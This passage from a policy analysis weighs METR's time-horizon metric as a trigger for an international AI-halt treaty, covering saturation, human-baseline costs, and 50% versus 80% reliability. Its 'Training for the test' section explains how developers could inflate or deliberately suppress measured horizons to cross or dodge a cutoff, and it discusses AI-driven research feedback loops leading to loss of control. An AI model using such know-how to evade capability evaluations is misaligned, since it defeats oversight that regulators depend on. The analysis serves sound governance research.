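A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates suggests that the choice of success rate matters even more for growth. The table shows where METR's curve would cross 50% and 80% if it passed through OpenAI's two figures for each month. Each band of task lengths is placed at the geometric mean of its endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

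| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% values lie far outside the two bands, and their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes may be a coincidence. The same data can still support both slow growth at 80%, as Naam says, and growth at 50% that is only a little slower than METR's recent trend. The curve became flatter between March and October, as agents improved most on the longer tasks and stayed unreliable on short ones.

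Naam has good evidence that a long horizon on METR's tasks does not carry over to a company's daily research, though he has not shown that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used an Anthropic index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. A treaty with a 40-hour cutoff would be close to being triggered on Todd's estimate, while OpenAI's agents have a 50% chance of success only on tasks of about two hours in their real work.

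Companies' internal data would make a poor trigger, however realistic. A company could lower its success rate just by giving its agents harder tasks, and inspectors couldn't easily tell that from ordinary changes in the work. The data could still help the parties check what a given result on the agreed suite means in practice.

### The case for software tasks

The best reason to base a trigger on software tasks is the theory that AI could become uncontrollable through a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces the next AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), expects the systems such a loop produces to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". On this view, a treaty should track the ability that drives the loop, because dangerous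 abilities would soon follow.

Some dangers don't require such a loop. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might want help with one laboratory step at a time, and each answer might take an expert only a few minutes. Because the person would carry the project from one step to the next, the model would not need a long time horizon, least of all on software tasks. The parties would need a separate test for biological help, and for any other specific ability they feared.

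The argument also assumes that AI research is largely software work, and much of it is. In early 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents more for research and infrastructure code than for anything else, and agents now also monitor training runs and answer technical questions. But OpenAI reports that high-level planning remains a minimal part of what agents produce, and people still decide which ideas to pursue. It expects compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast.

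Good judgment about research may therefore matter more than the ability to complete long coding tasks. OpenAI researchers who worked on the first stage of training said people came up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) reports that this had begun to change by GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when some of the researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. METR has also begun to test judgment. According to Newsroom America, its staff found that none of the evaluations that models designed were useful.

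Finally, success on the suite has to correspond to faster research in practice. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the gain.

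If this is right, the feedback loop has already started, while agents still fail most of the longer tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. But METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, so the finding shows that AI helps produce models that do better on the kind of task in METR's suite. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

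The theory supports a suite of AI research tasks better than METR's present mixture, which includes cybersecurity contests. Performance in those contests is weak evidence of whether a model can improve other models. A better suite would contain tasks from every stage of AI research, including choosing what to try, in proportions set by the treaty.

### Training for the test

A developer can lengthen a model's horizon by training it on tasks like those in the suite. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 TH1 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the best models' horizons fell during 2025. METR had published the topic of each HCAST task, and most of those in this range were machine-learning problems or cybersecurity contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer could generate thousands of similar exercises, or buy them from data vendors,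 and train the model on them.

Companies have commercial reasons to improve at the kind of work METR tests, and OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex models at it, though the researcher does not accuse any company of training for METR's chart. Marcus and Davis say developers have probably produced a lot of extra training data for software benchmarks. Code also suits reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for correct results, because programs can check it automatically. METR's horizons therefore probably grow faster than AI ability in other fields.

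A few tasks can change the time horizon a lot. By another commenter's count, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% overall on METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%, yet Opus's horizon was about twice as long. If every task counted equally, that five-point gap would be eight or nine tasks out of 170.

Practice on hacking exercises may make a model better at hacking. The longer horizon then reflects a real ability, though a narrower one than the treaty's drafters had in mind. If the model has seen the task itself or its solution, the longer horizon may reflect only memory. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in TH1. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another ten used public tasks without public solutions. Marcus and Davis are less worried, because METR keeps most of the problems unpublished.

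If recent models had succeeded on TH1 mainly by remembering answers, their horizons should have fallen when METR added 73 tasks to the suite, but they rose. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because the new tasks also came from HCAST and models may have seen some of them.

A developer could keep a model's horizon under a cutoff by leaving a tested domain out of its training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been an accidental example. It succeeded on about 60% of TH1 tasks of one to two hours, but METR's curve gave it a 50% horizon of only about an hour because it failed every task between two and four hours. There were six such tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the researcher suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons. A developer could deliberately build an excellent AI researcher that stayed under the cutoff because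 it was bad at hacking.

A treaty could counter this by setting a separate cutoff for each domain and requiring a halt when a model passed any of them. But each domain would need enough long tasks, and the 31 in TH1.1 are too few to divide among domains.

Keeping the suite secret would stop developers from training on the exact tasks and make memorized answers much less likely. Developers could still train on the domains or neglect them, since the treaty itself would have to say what kind of ability it limits. Secrecy also weakens with each test, because the tasks pass through the computers that run the model. When METR tests an open model, it looks for a provider that keeps no record of the tasks. It would be harder to trust a developer running its own model to keep no record, whoever kept the suite.

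Replacing some tasks before each round of testing would limit the damage from leaks. But each replacement would change the measured horizons for reasons unrelated to the models, as TH1.1 did, so the parties would have to convert the cutoff to the new suite every time. Keeping a core of old tasks would make the conversion easier, but those tasks would be the most likely to have leaked.

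## Building tests that take people weeks or months

A task suite is saturated once a model solves most of its hardest tasks. On an ordinary test, scores then stop rising. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, on which the best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. They can hardly score higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no maximum, so when a model fails too few tasks to bring the fitted curve down, the estimate becomes imprecise instead of levelling off.

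### How TH1.1 saturated

Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, which is why METR warns about horizons above that length. The suite was adequate while horizons were a few hours long. On TH1, the top of the 95% confidence interval (the range of values plausible given the data) for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR reduced this to 2.3 times in TH1.1 by doubling the number of tasks that take eight hours or more.

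Claude Opus 4.6 then had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from five to 66 hours. A government with a 40-hour cutoff would have learned only that the model was somewhere between an eighth of the limit and well over it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. According to the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, four of them reliably, and always failed the other five.

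Saturation also makes the choice of statistics matter more. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty on steep slopes lowered the newest models' horizons more than those of earlier models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, already describes TH1.1 as "nearly saturated". TH1.1's successor did not arrive until November, so for most of 2026 METR had no test suite that could have supported a 40-hour trigger.

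The longest tasks have to be well above the cutoff. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours succeeds on 27% of 80-hour tasks and 12% of 160-hour tasks. To measure this decline, a tester needs many tasks up to about four times as long as the cutoff. That means including tasks that take people a month for a 40-hour cutoff, or four months for a one-month cutoff.

### METR's November 2026 update

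Kinniment and colleagues published their update on 20 November 2026. It covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology news outlet The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon, models were already at or near a 40-hour cutoff by the time METR had a suite that could measure it. At the same pace, they would reach a month in a little over seven months, around mid-2027.

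METR acknowledges that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, compared with 29% in TH1.1. The figure of about a week therefore depends heavily on judgments of how long the work would take.

A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had advised, especially when a suite gains longer tasks, reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how human time relates to difficulty for AI. METR's update includes an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics. These diagnostics matter for a trigger because difficulty may not rise evenly at these lengths. If month-long tasks were barely harder for AI than week-long ones, as half-hour tasks were barely harder than two-minute ones, a small improvement could take a model from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon. Drafters who knew of a range where difficulty barely rises would want to set the cutoff below it.

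METR also tested judgment using tasks with no checkable answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America and Faisal both report that METR's staff found none of the designs from the first task good enough to use. They also report that Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model of September 2026, reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard that a design can meet without being one that METR would run. A treaty clause about "useful" AI-designed evaluations would not have been triggered in November, but one tied to METR's bar might have been.

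Neither task yields a time horizon. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move toward more creative tests but thinks much more work is needed.

METR had already used a small set of hard tasks in place of a large suite when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. The aim was to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR stated that the work was not meant to check compliance with any threshold in the company's policies, but a treaty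 trigger requires that kind of check. Five tasks may support an expert's opinion about a model, but they are far too few to fit a time-horizon curve.

### What timing people would cost

METR has valued skilled technical labor at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026). The table applies that rate to a set of 30 tasks, with three people timed on each and a month counted as 167 working hours. The last column shows how much the best horizon grows while one person completes one task, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

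| Length of task | One attempt | 30 tasks, three people each | Growth of the best horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $6,000 | $540,000 | 1.05 times |
| One month | $25,000 | $2.25 million | 1.2 times |
| Three months | $75,000 | $6.75 million | 1.8 times |
| One year | $300,000 | $27 million | 10 times |

The actual cost would be higher, because METR counts only successful attempts and people often fail long tasks. If half the attempts failed after the full working time, the cost would double. Paying METR's lowest rate, $50 an hour, would cut the cost by two-thirds.

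These are small sums for governments. Month-long baselines for 30 tasks would cost about as much as 72 H100 chips did in 2025. They would take about 15,000 hours, six times the human work behind all of TH1. Finding the people would be harder than paying them. Lee expects METR to struggle, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend weeks on a single task. According to a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the baselines for METR's existing tasks took several researcher-years and remain incomplete. The writer expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially.

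Programmers' use of AI also makes long tests harder to build. In a recent METR study of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. Some also now run agents on several jobs at once, which makes it hard to measure the time spent on each. A baseliner who may not use AI for a month would give up much more than the developers in that study. The few who agreed might be unusual, and cheating would be harder to catch over a month than over an afternoon. But if baseliners could use AI, their times would fall as AI improved, and the amount of work in a "40-hour task" would change each year.

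The time needed to build long tests is less of a problem for a treaty than for METR. METR wants to measure every new model, so it needs longer tasks each time the best models improve, and it falls further behind during a three-month baseline. A treaty with a fixed cutoff needs tasks only up to about four times the cutoff, and if the halt works, later models won't require longer ones. Ninety people can also work in parallel during the same month. For a 40-hour cutoff, ten tasks each of 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours, with three people on each, would take 9,000 hours and cost $1.35 million, or $2.7 million if half the attempts failed. The parties could finish this before the treaty entered into force if they started before models reached the cutoff.

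### Substitutes for timing people

The cheapest substitute is an expert's estimate of how long a task would take. METR used such estimates for most of TH1.1's longest tasks, sometimes drawing on how long staff took when they checked a task for faults.

Independent errors in estimates of how long tasks take people do little harm, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included, and the confidence intervals widened by only 14%. An error in the same direction across all tasks does far more harm. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the usual difference between one person and another shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

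The same analysis found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A model with a 30-hour horizon under METR's rule would then have a horizon of 38 to 44 hours, which could put it on either side of a 40-hour cutoff. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, so these errors are a bigger problem for a fixed cutoff than for METR's trend line. The trend could be more affected if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, as it may have done, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

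States could settle the matter by agreeing on each task's length in advance and never reopening it. Every model would then be measured against the same lengths, even if they were wrong. But if the experts had estimated the long tasks at half their true length, a halt that the parties believed they had set at 40 hours would take effect at 80 hours of real work.

A second substitute is a project people have already finished, whose labor researchers can estimate afterward. METR tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each one-percent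 gain. If that rate held throughout, the whole project took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR calls the rate very uncertain. Early gains were probably easier, so the true total may be much lower.

The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. An agent or person who has read the published record can skip those ideas, so the original labor overstates how hard the task is now. The same applies to rebuilding an existing program, as agents do in Epoch AI's MirrorCode suite. Agents have already done long jobs of this kind. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a machine) and a port of a very large game, all of which would take people weeks or months. Such tasks are attractive because a program can compare the copy with the original. But the original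 programmers also had to decide what to build, and parts of their code may have been in the agent's training data. Rating the task by their labor would overstate the horizon and make the trigger fire early.

Most month-long work is also vaguer than rebuilding a program. If a test suite were extended to month-long tasks only by asking agents to rebuild existing software, measured horizons might rise quickly while agents' ability at other work grew slowly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher doubted that METR's team could easily create new software tasks, similar to the old ones, that would measure agents' true horizons.

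If a test is graded by degree, nobody has to finish it. In the speedrun, an agent's result is the percentage by which it speeds up the training, which METR can compare with what people achieve for the same money. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people achieve equal results. It gave six models the speedrun's March 2026 record to improve on and up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be chance. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which would be about 16 and 24 hours of human work at 16 hours per percent. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

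A graded task is harder to saturate, since there is usually another percent to gain. Its weakness is that percentages must be converted to hours, and here the conversion depends on interviews about one contest. The expenditure horizon is also a poor trigger for a halt, because cheaper computing would let agents do more for the same money, lengthening their horizon even if their abilities had not changed.

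Price would be a poor substitute for completion time, even though clients already pay for millions of hours of programming. When OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer test from paid freelance jobs, it found that a job's price did not correlate with how often models succeeded at it. Researchers therefore could not set a cutoff in dollars by fitting a curve of success rate against price.

Timing people on tasks near the treaty's cutoff length looks worth the money, while experts could estimate how long the other tasks take. The parties could also time people on a random sample of the estimated tasks to see whether the experts' estimates tend to be too high or too low, and by how much.

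### Keeping a suite in working order

METR changed or dropped 40% of its tasks in the ten months between TH1 and TH1.1. Some instructions were confusing, some scoring programs contained errors, and some tasks were easy to pass by cheating. METR also changed the human completion times for 26 tasks. Faults still appear during testing, and METR may then have to repair the task and restart its runs.

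Faults in long tasks cost more to find than faults in short ones, and they do more damage. If a baseliner discovered a contradiction in the instructions three weeks into a month-long task, about $18,000 of work would be lost. If nobody found the contradiction, the faulty task would remain one of the few that determine whether a strong model has crossed the cutoff. Before anyone sees the results, the parties would need a rule in place on who may repair a task. Otherwise a state could claim that tasks were faulty to overturn its model's result, whether a pass or a fail.

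Longer tasks also make leaks more expensive. If three people each attempt a task at $150 an hour, the human baselines for replacing a leaked one-hour task cost $450. Replacing a month-long task costs $75,000 and takes at least a month. The parties could commission a reserve of timed tasks at the start, so that a leak would not leave them without a working test.

Tasks also go out of date as programming tools improve. A job that took a week in 2026 may take a day once someone publishes a library that does most of it. Testers could keep each task's original tools so that the human times stayed valid, but the tasks would gradually become less like current work. If they updated the tools, they would have to time people again.

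The program that runs the tests can also affect the measured horizon. In January METR replaced its own program, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same TH1 tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and that of o3 fell from 94 to 78. Much of this was probably chance, and when METR ran three models on the new suite with both programs, the results differed by no more than three minutes. But two of the five models it compared on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better with Vivaria. A state whose model measured slightly over the cutoff would have reason to argue for the other program, so the treaty should name one and require tests on both the old and new programs before any replacement.

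Linking an old suite to a new one requires models that testers can still run. METR could not re-estimate every model for TH1.1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them. It ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks with the old software before those models became unavailable. A treaty could require developers to keep named reference models available to testers.

Saturation limits even this method, because TH1.1 gives no reliable horizon for models above 16 hours. Any conversion from TH1.1 to its successor therefore has to come from weaker models, and the change from TH1 to TH1.1 showed that such a conversion can be badly wrong for stronger ones. If the parties had written their cutoff in hours on a saturated suite, they would do better to negotiate a new number on a suite that can measure much longer horizons than to convert the old one.

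## Choosing between 50% and 80% reliability

A cutoff in hours means little unless the parties also specify how often the agent must succeed. METR publishes two horizons for each model, at 50% and 80% success, and reads both off the same fitted curve. An agent that completes half of 40-hour tasks is much weaker than one that completes 80% of them. The choice between the two rates can move the date of a halt by most of a year.

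### Deriving the 80% horizon

The logistic curve gives an agent's odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h50 and a slope of β, the odds on a task of length t are exp(β(log₂ h50 − log₂ t)). An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Setting the expression equal to 4, taking natural logarithms and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

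h80 = h50 × 2^(−ln 4 / β)

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 2 raised to the power −1.386/slope, where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, so it depends only on the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on TH1 at roughly 0.6, which makes the exponent −2.31 and the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be 6.1 hours, and with a slope of 0.4, it would be under 1.5 hours.

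*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) expresses the same relation as 4^(−1/β) because it measures the slope against the natural logarithm of task length. A slope of 0.6 on METR's scale is about 0.87 on Zhao's. A treaty that fixed the slope would have to specify the scale.

### The measured gap

The pairs of 50% and 80% horizons that METR has published imply different slopes for different models, so a treaty cannot state one horizon and let anyone calculate the other. The last column shows the slope for each pair.

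| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TH1, first published | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 times | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TH1, March 2026 | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 times | 0.95 |
| GPT-5, TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 5.5 times | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 10.7 times | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 times | 0.37 |
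| Claude Mythos Preview, TH1.1 | at least 16 hours | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 times | at most 0.59 |

(The comparison with OpenAI's internal data used four hours for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which would narrow its gap to at least fourfold.)

METR added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart a little over four months apart. From the first model to the second, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. A government would have seen rapid progress if its cutoff used the 50% horizon, but almost none if it used the 80% horizon.

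A change in METR's software probably explains part of the variation. The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe the same model on the same suite, and the later one comes from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Between the two, METR (2026) removed the penalty that had flattened its curves, and a steeper curve brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. The figures for GPT-5 and both Opus models predate that correction, so they probably overstate the gap.

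The 80% horizon also comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. As METR (2026) explained in a January post on the measure's limitations, the curve has only two parameters and cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. If the invented six-task agent used earlier to illustrate the fit passes the 16-hour task once instead of never, its 50% horizon rises, but its 80% horizon falls from 84 minutes to 76. If it passes that task all six times, its 50% horizon is about five times as long as before, but its 80% horizon drops to about 40 minutes. An 80% trigger would therefore place the improved agent further from the cutoff.

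Failures on easy tasks also lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If the original six-task agent fails one of its six runs on the 30-minute task, its 50% horizon falls by 12% and its 80% horizon by 29%. A developer that wanted a low score would find the 80% horizon easier to lower.

Some of the variation between models in the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may be noise, because the shared-slope curve that Nguyen and Fithian tested did better than METR's separate slopes on every measure at the 80% level. With a shared slope, the ratio is the same for every model. A 50% cutoff of 40 hours and an 80% cutoff of about eight hours would then be equivalent as long as the slope stayed near 0.6.

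The parties would also have to define "80%". In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) gives two reasonable meanings. An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or it might succeed on 80% of attempts at tasks drawn at random from that length. The two meanings give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% the horizons differ about tenfold in Moss's model, because unusually hard tasks pull the average down more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes under the first meaning and less than one minute under the second.

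Moss initially thought that METR used the first meaning, but accepted a METR researcher's correction that its curve covers every task of a given length, which is closer to the second. For the newest model in the comparison, apparently Opus 4.5, the researcher compared METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's figures of 110 minutes and five minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figures were low because they mixed tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones. Competent analysts using largely the same data therefore disagree severalfold about the 80% horizon, though their 50% horizons are much closer. A clause that uses the 80% horizon would need to specify the statistical model and state that 80% is the average success rate over all tasks of the given length.

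### What the rate does to the date

Suppose the parties have agreed on a 40-hour threshold but not on whether to measure it at 50% or 80% reliability. If horizons double every 3.6 months, choosing 80% delays the trigger by 3.6 months for each doubling between the 80% and 50% horizons. The last column gives the 80% threshold that would be reached at the same time as 40 hours at 50%.

| Gap between the horizons | Delay if the cutoff is 40 hours at 80% | 80% cutoff equivalent to 40 hours at 50% |
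|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 5 months | 14.5 hours |
| 5.2 times | 9 months | 7.7 hours |
| 10.7 times | 12 months | 3.7 hours |
| 13.8 times | 14 months | 2.9 hours |

These delays assume that both horizons grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for models up to early 2025, 212 days at 50% and 213 at 80%. OpenAI's internal data suggest that reliability on real work has since lagged, in which case the delays would be longer.

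An 80% clause therefore triggers later than a 50% clause only if both use the same number of hours. Negotiators could agree on 80% to satisfy a party that distrusts a 50% success rate, then lower the hours to compensate. But they would have to guess the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and the equivalent cutoff differs fivefold between the smallest and largest gaps in the table.

### A constant rate of failure

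Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation for why an agent that can do an eight-hour task might fail at a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, measured by the time a human would need, then an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one eight-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing two in a row. Its 50% horizon therefore works like a radioactive half-life.

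This model has no slope to estimate, so it predicts one fixed ratio for all agents. The chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/h50, which gives

h80 = h50 × (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) ≈ 0.32 × h50

Ord calculated that, at METR's old doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same ratio between the two horizons means a delay of about six months.

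Ord's prediction fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it was based on. That model's 80% horizon was 0.25 of its 50% horizon as first published, and 0.36 in the later figures. The ratio is lower for newer models: 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.09 for Opus 4.5 and at most 0.19 for Mythos Preview. A treaty that used Ord's ratio to convert a 50% cutoff into an 80% one would set the 80% cutoff too high, so the halt would come late.

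Ord had compared the curves by eye. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and every model came out below 1, so their failure rates appeared to fall as a task went on. This convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a half-life after all.

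METR's logistic curve fit the data about as well as the Weibull curve. Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven models, and an overall comparison slightly favored the logistic curve. The two give nearly the same horizons between 20% and 80% success, so a treaty that used either 50% or 80% could adopt METR's formula and lose little.

Zhao shows that we cannot tell from the fitted curve whether agents really become less likely to fail as they work. If each task had its own constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others, average success would fall quickly at first as tasks got longer, because the agent would fail the hard kinds, then slowly, because it would keep passing the easy kinds. The failure rate would appear to fall even though it was constant for every task. Zhao proves that any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could have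 arisen this way. That includes the curves of all the newer models in the table of pairs.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Using METR's records, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly falls over the course of a task, and found some evidence that the rate does not fall for the five strongest models on TH1. On TH1.1, that evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The analysis depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot test, but it suggests that Ord's original idea could still be roughly right about individual tasks, even though it fails as a formula for the 80% horizon.

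### Matching the rate to the harm

Agents that succeed half the time are useful where failure does little harm and success is easy to recognize. A hacker who sends an agent against a hundred systems may need it to get into only one, and will know when it has. An AI company can give agents many ideas for speeding up a training run, test the results and keep those that work. In both cases people can already exploit the ability that a 50% horizon measures, and a clause based on the 80% horizon would not count it.

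Supporters of a 50% cutoff can also argue that users can retry failed tasks. If attempts were independent, giving an agent with a 50% success rate three attempts would raise that rate above 80% for three times the compute. But retries do not help with tasks that an agent always fails, which made up about a third of those near GPT-5's horizon. Even unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate from 50% to only about 67%.

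GPT-5 is not the only model with this pattern. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all passes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% were. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older test on customer-service tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and passed all eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed all eight 2% of the time.

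The same pattern makes a 50% agent more dependable than its success rate alone would indicate. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which models have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. It was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon. With independent runs and a slope of 0.6, it would have been nearly seven times shorter. So an agent can do a good share of the tasks at its 50% horizon almost every time, and someone who knows which ones can rely on it for those.

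Unattended work calls for a higher success rate, because one unnoticed failure can spoil everything after it. An agent that does ten tasks in sequence, each with an 80% chance of success, completes all ten 11% of the time. At 50% per task it does so 0.1% of the time, and at 98% about 82% of the time. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, because reliability matters and the results are hard to check.

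This weakens the case for 80% in particular, which is more reliability than a well-supervised user needs and far less than an unsupervised system needs. METR included the 80% horizon to check that its results were robust, not to mark a level of danger, and the January post describes it as something of an afterthought.

For a single catastrophic act, even 50% reliability may be too high a standard, because a government that feared one successful attack would still worry about an agent with a 20% chance of success. The fitted curve is symmetrical, so at a slope of 0.6 an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 20% horizon of about 200 hours. A cutoff of 40 hours at 20% would take effect about eight months before the same cutoff at 50%. But the curve at low success rates depends on the longest tasks in the suite, which are the fewest and the least accurately timed.

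A 50% threshold fits best if the fear is that AI will speed up AI research, because early on, researchers hand tasks to agents, check the results and rerun the ones that failed. Agents would need much higher reliability to run the whole process without people, but a halt is supposed to happen before then.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes. To measure the 99% horizon, METR would need many very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to METR's methods and to broken tasks.

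METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. A treaty cutoff based on the 99% horizon would then never take effect, however capable the models became.

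Extending the fitted curve does not solve the problem, because curves that agree in the middle diverge at the ends. Ord found that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does. That would shorten the five-minute horizon to about 15 seconds, and the data do not show which curve is right. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but has not been able to measure them.

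### Options for a clause

The simplest clause uses one success rate, and the evidence favors 50% over 80%. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to the choice of statistical model and to mistakes on easy tasks, and it does not usually fall when an agent gets better at long tasks. Parties that care about reliable work can lower the threshold in hours instead of raising the success rate.

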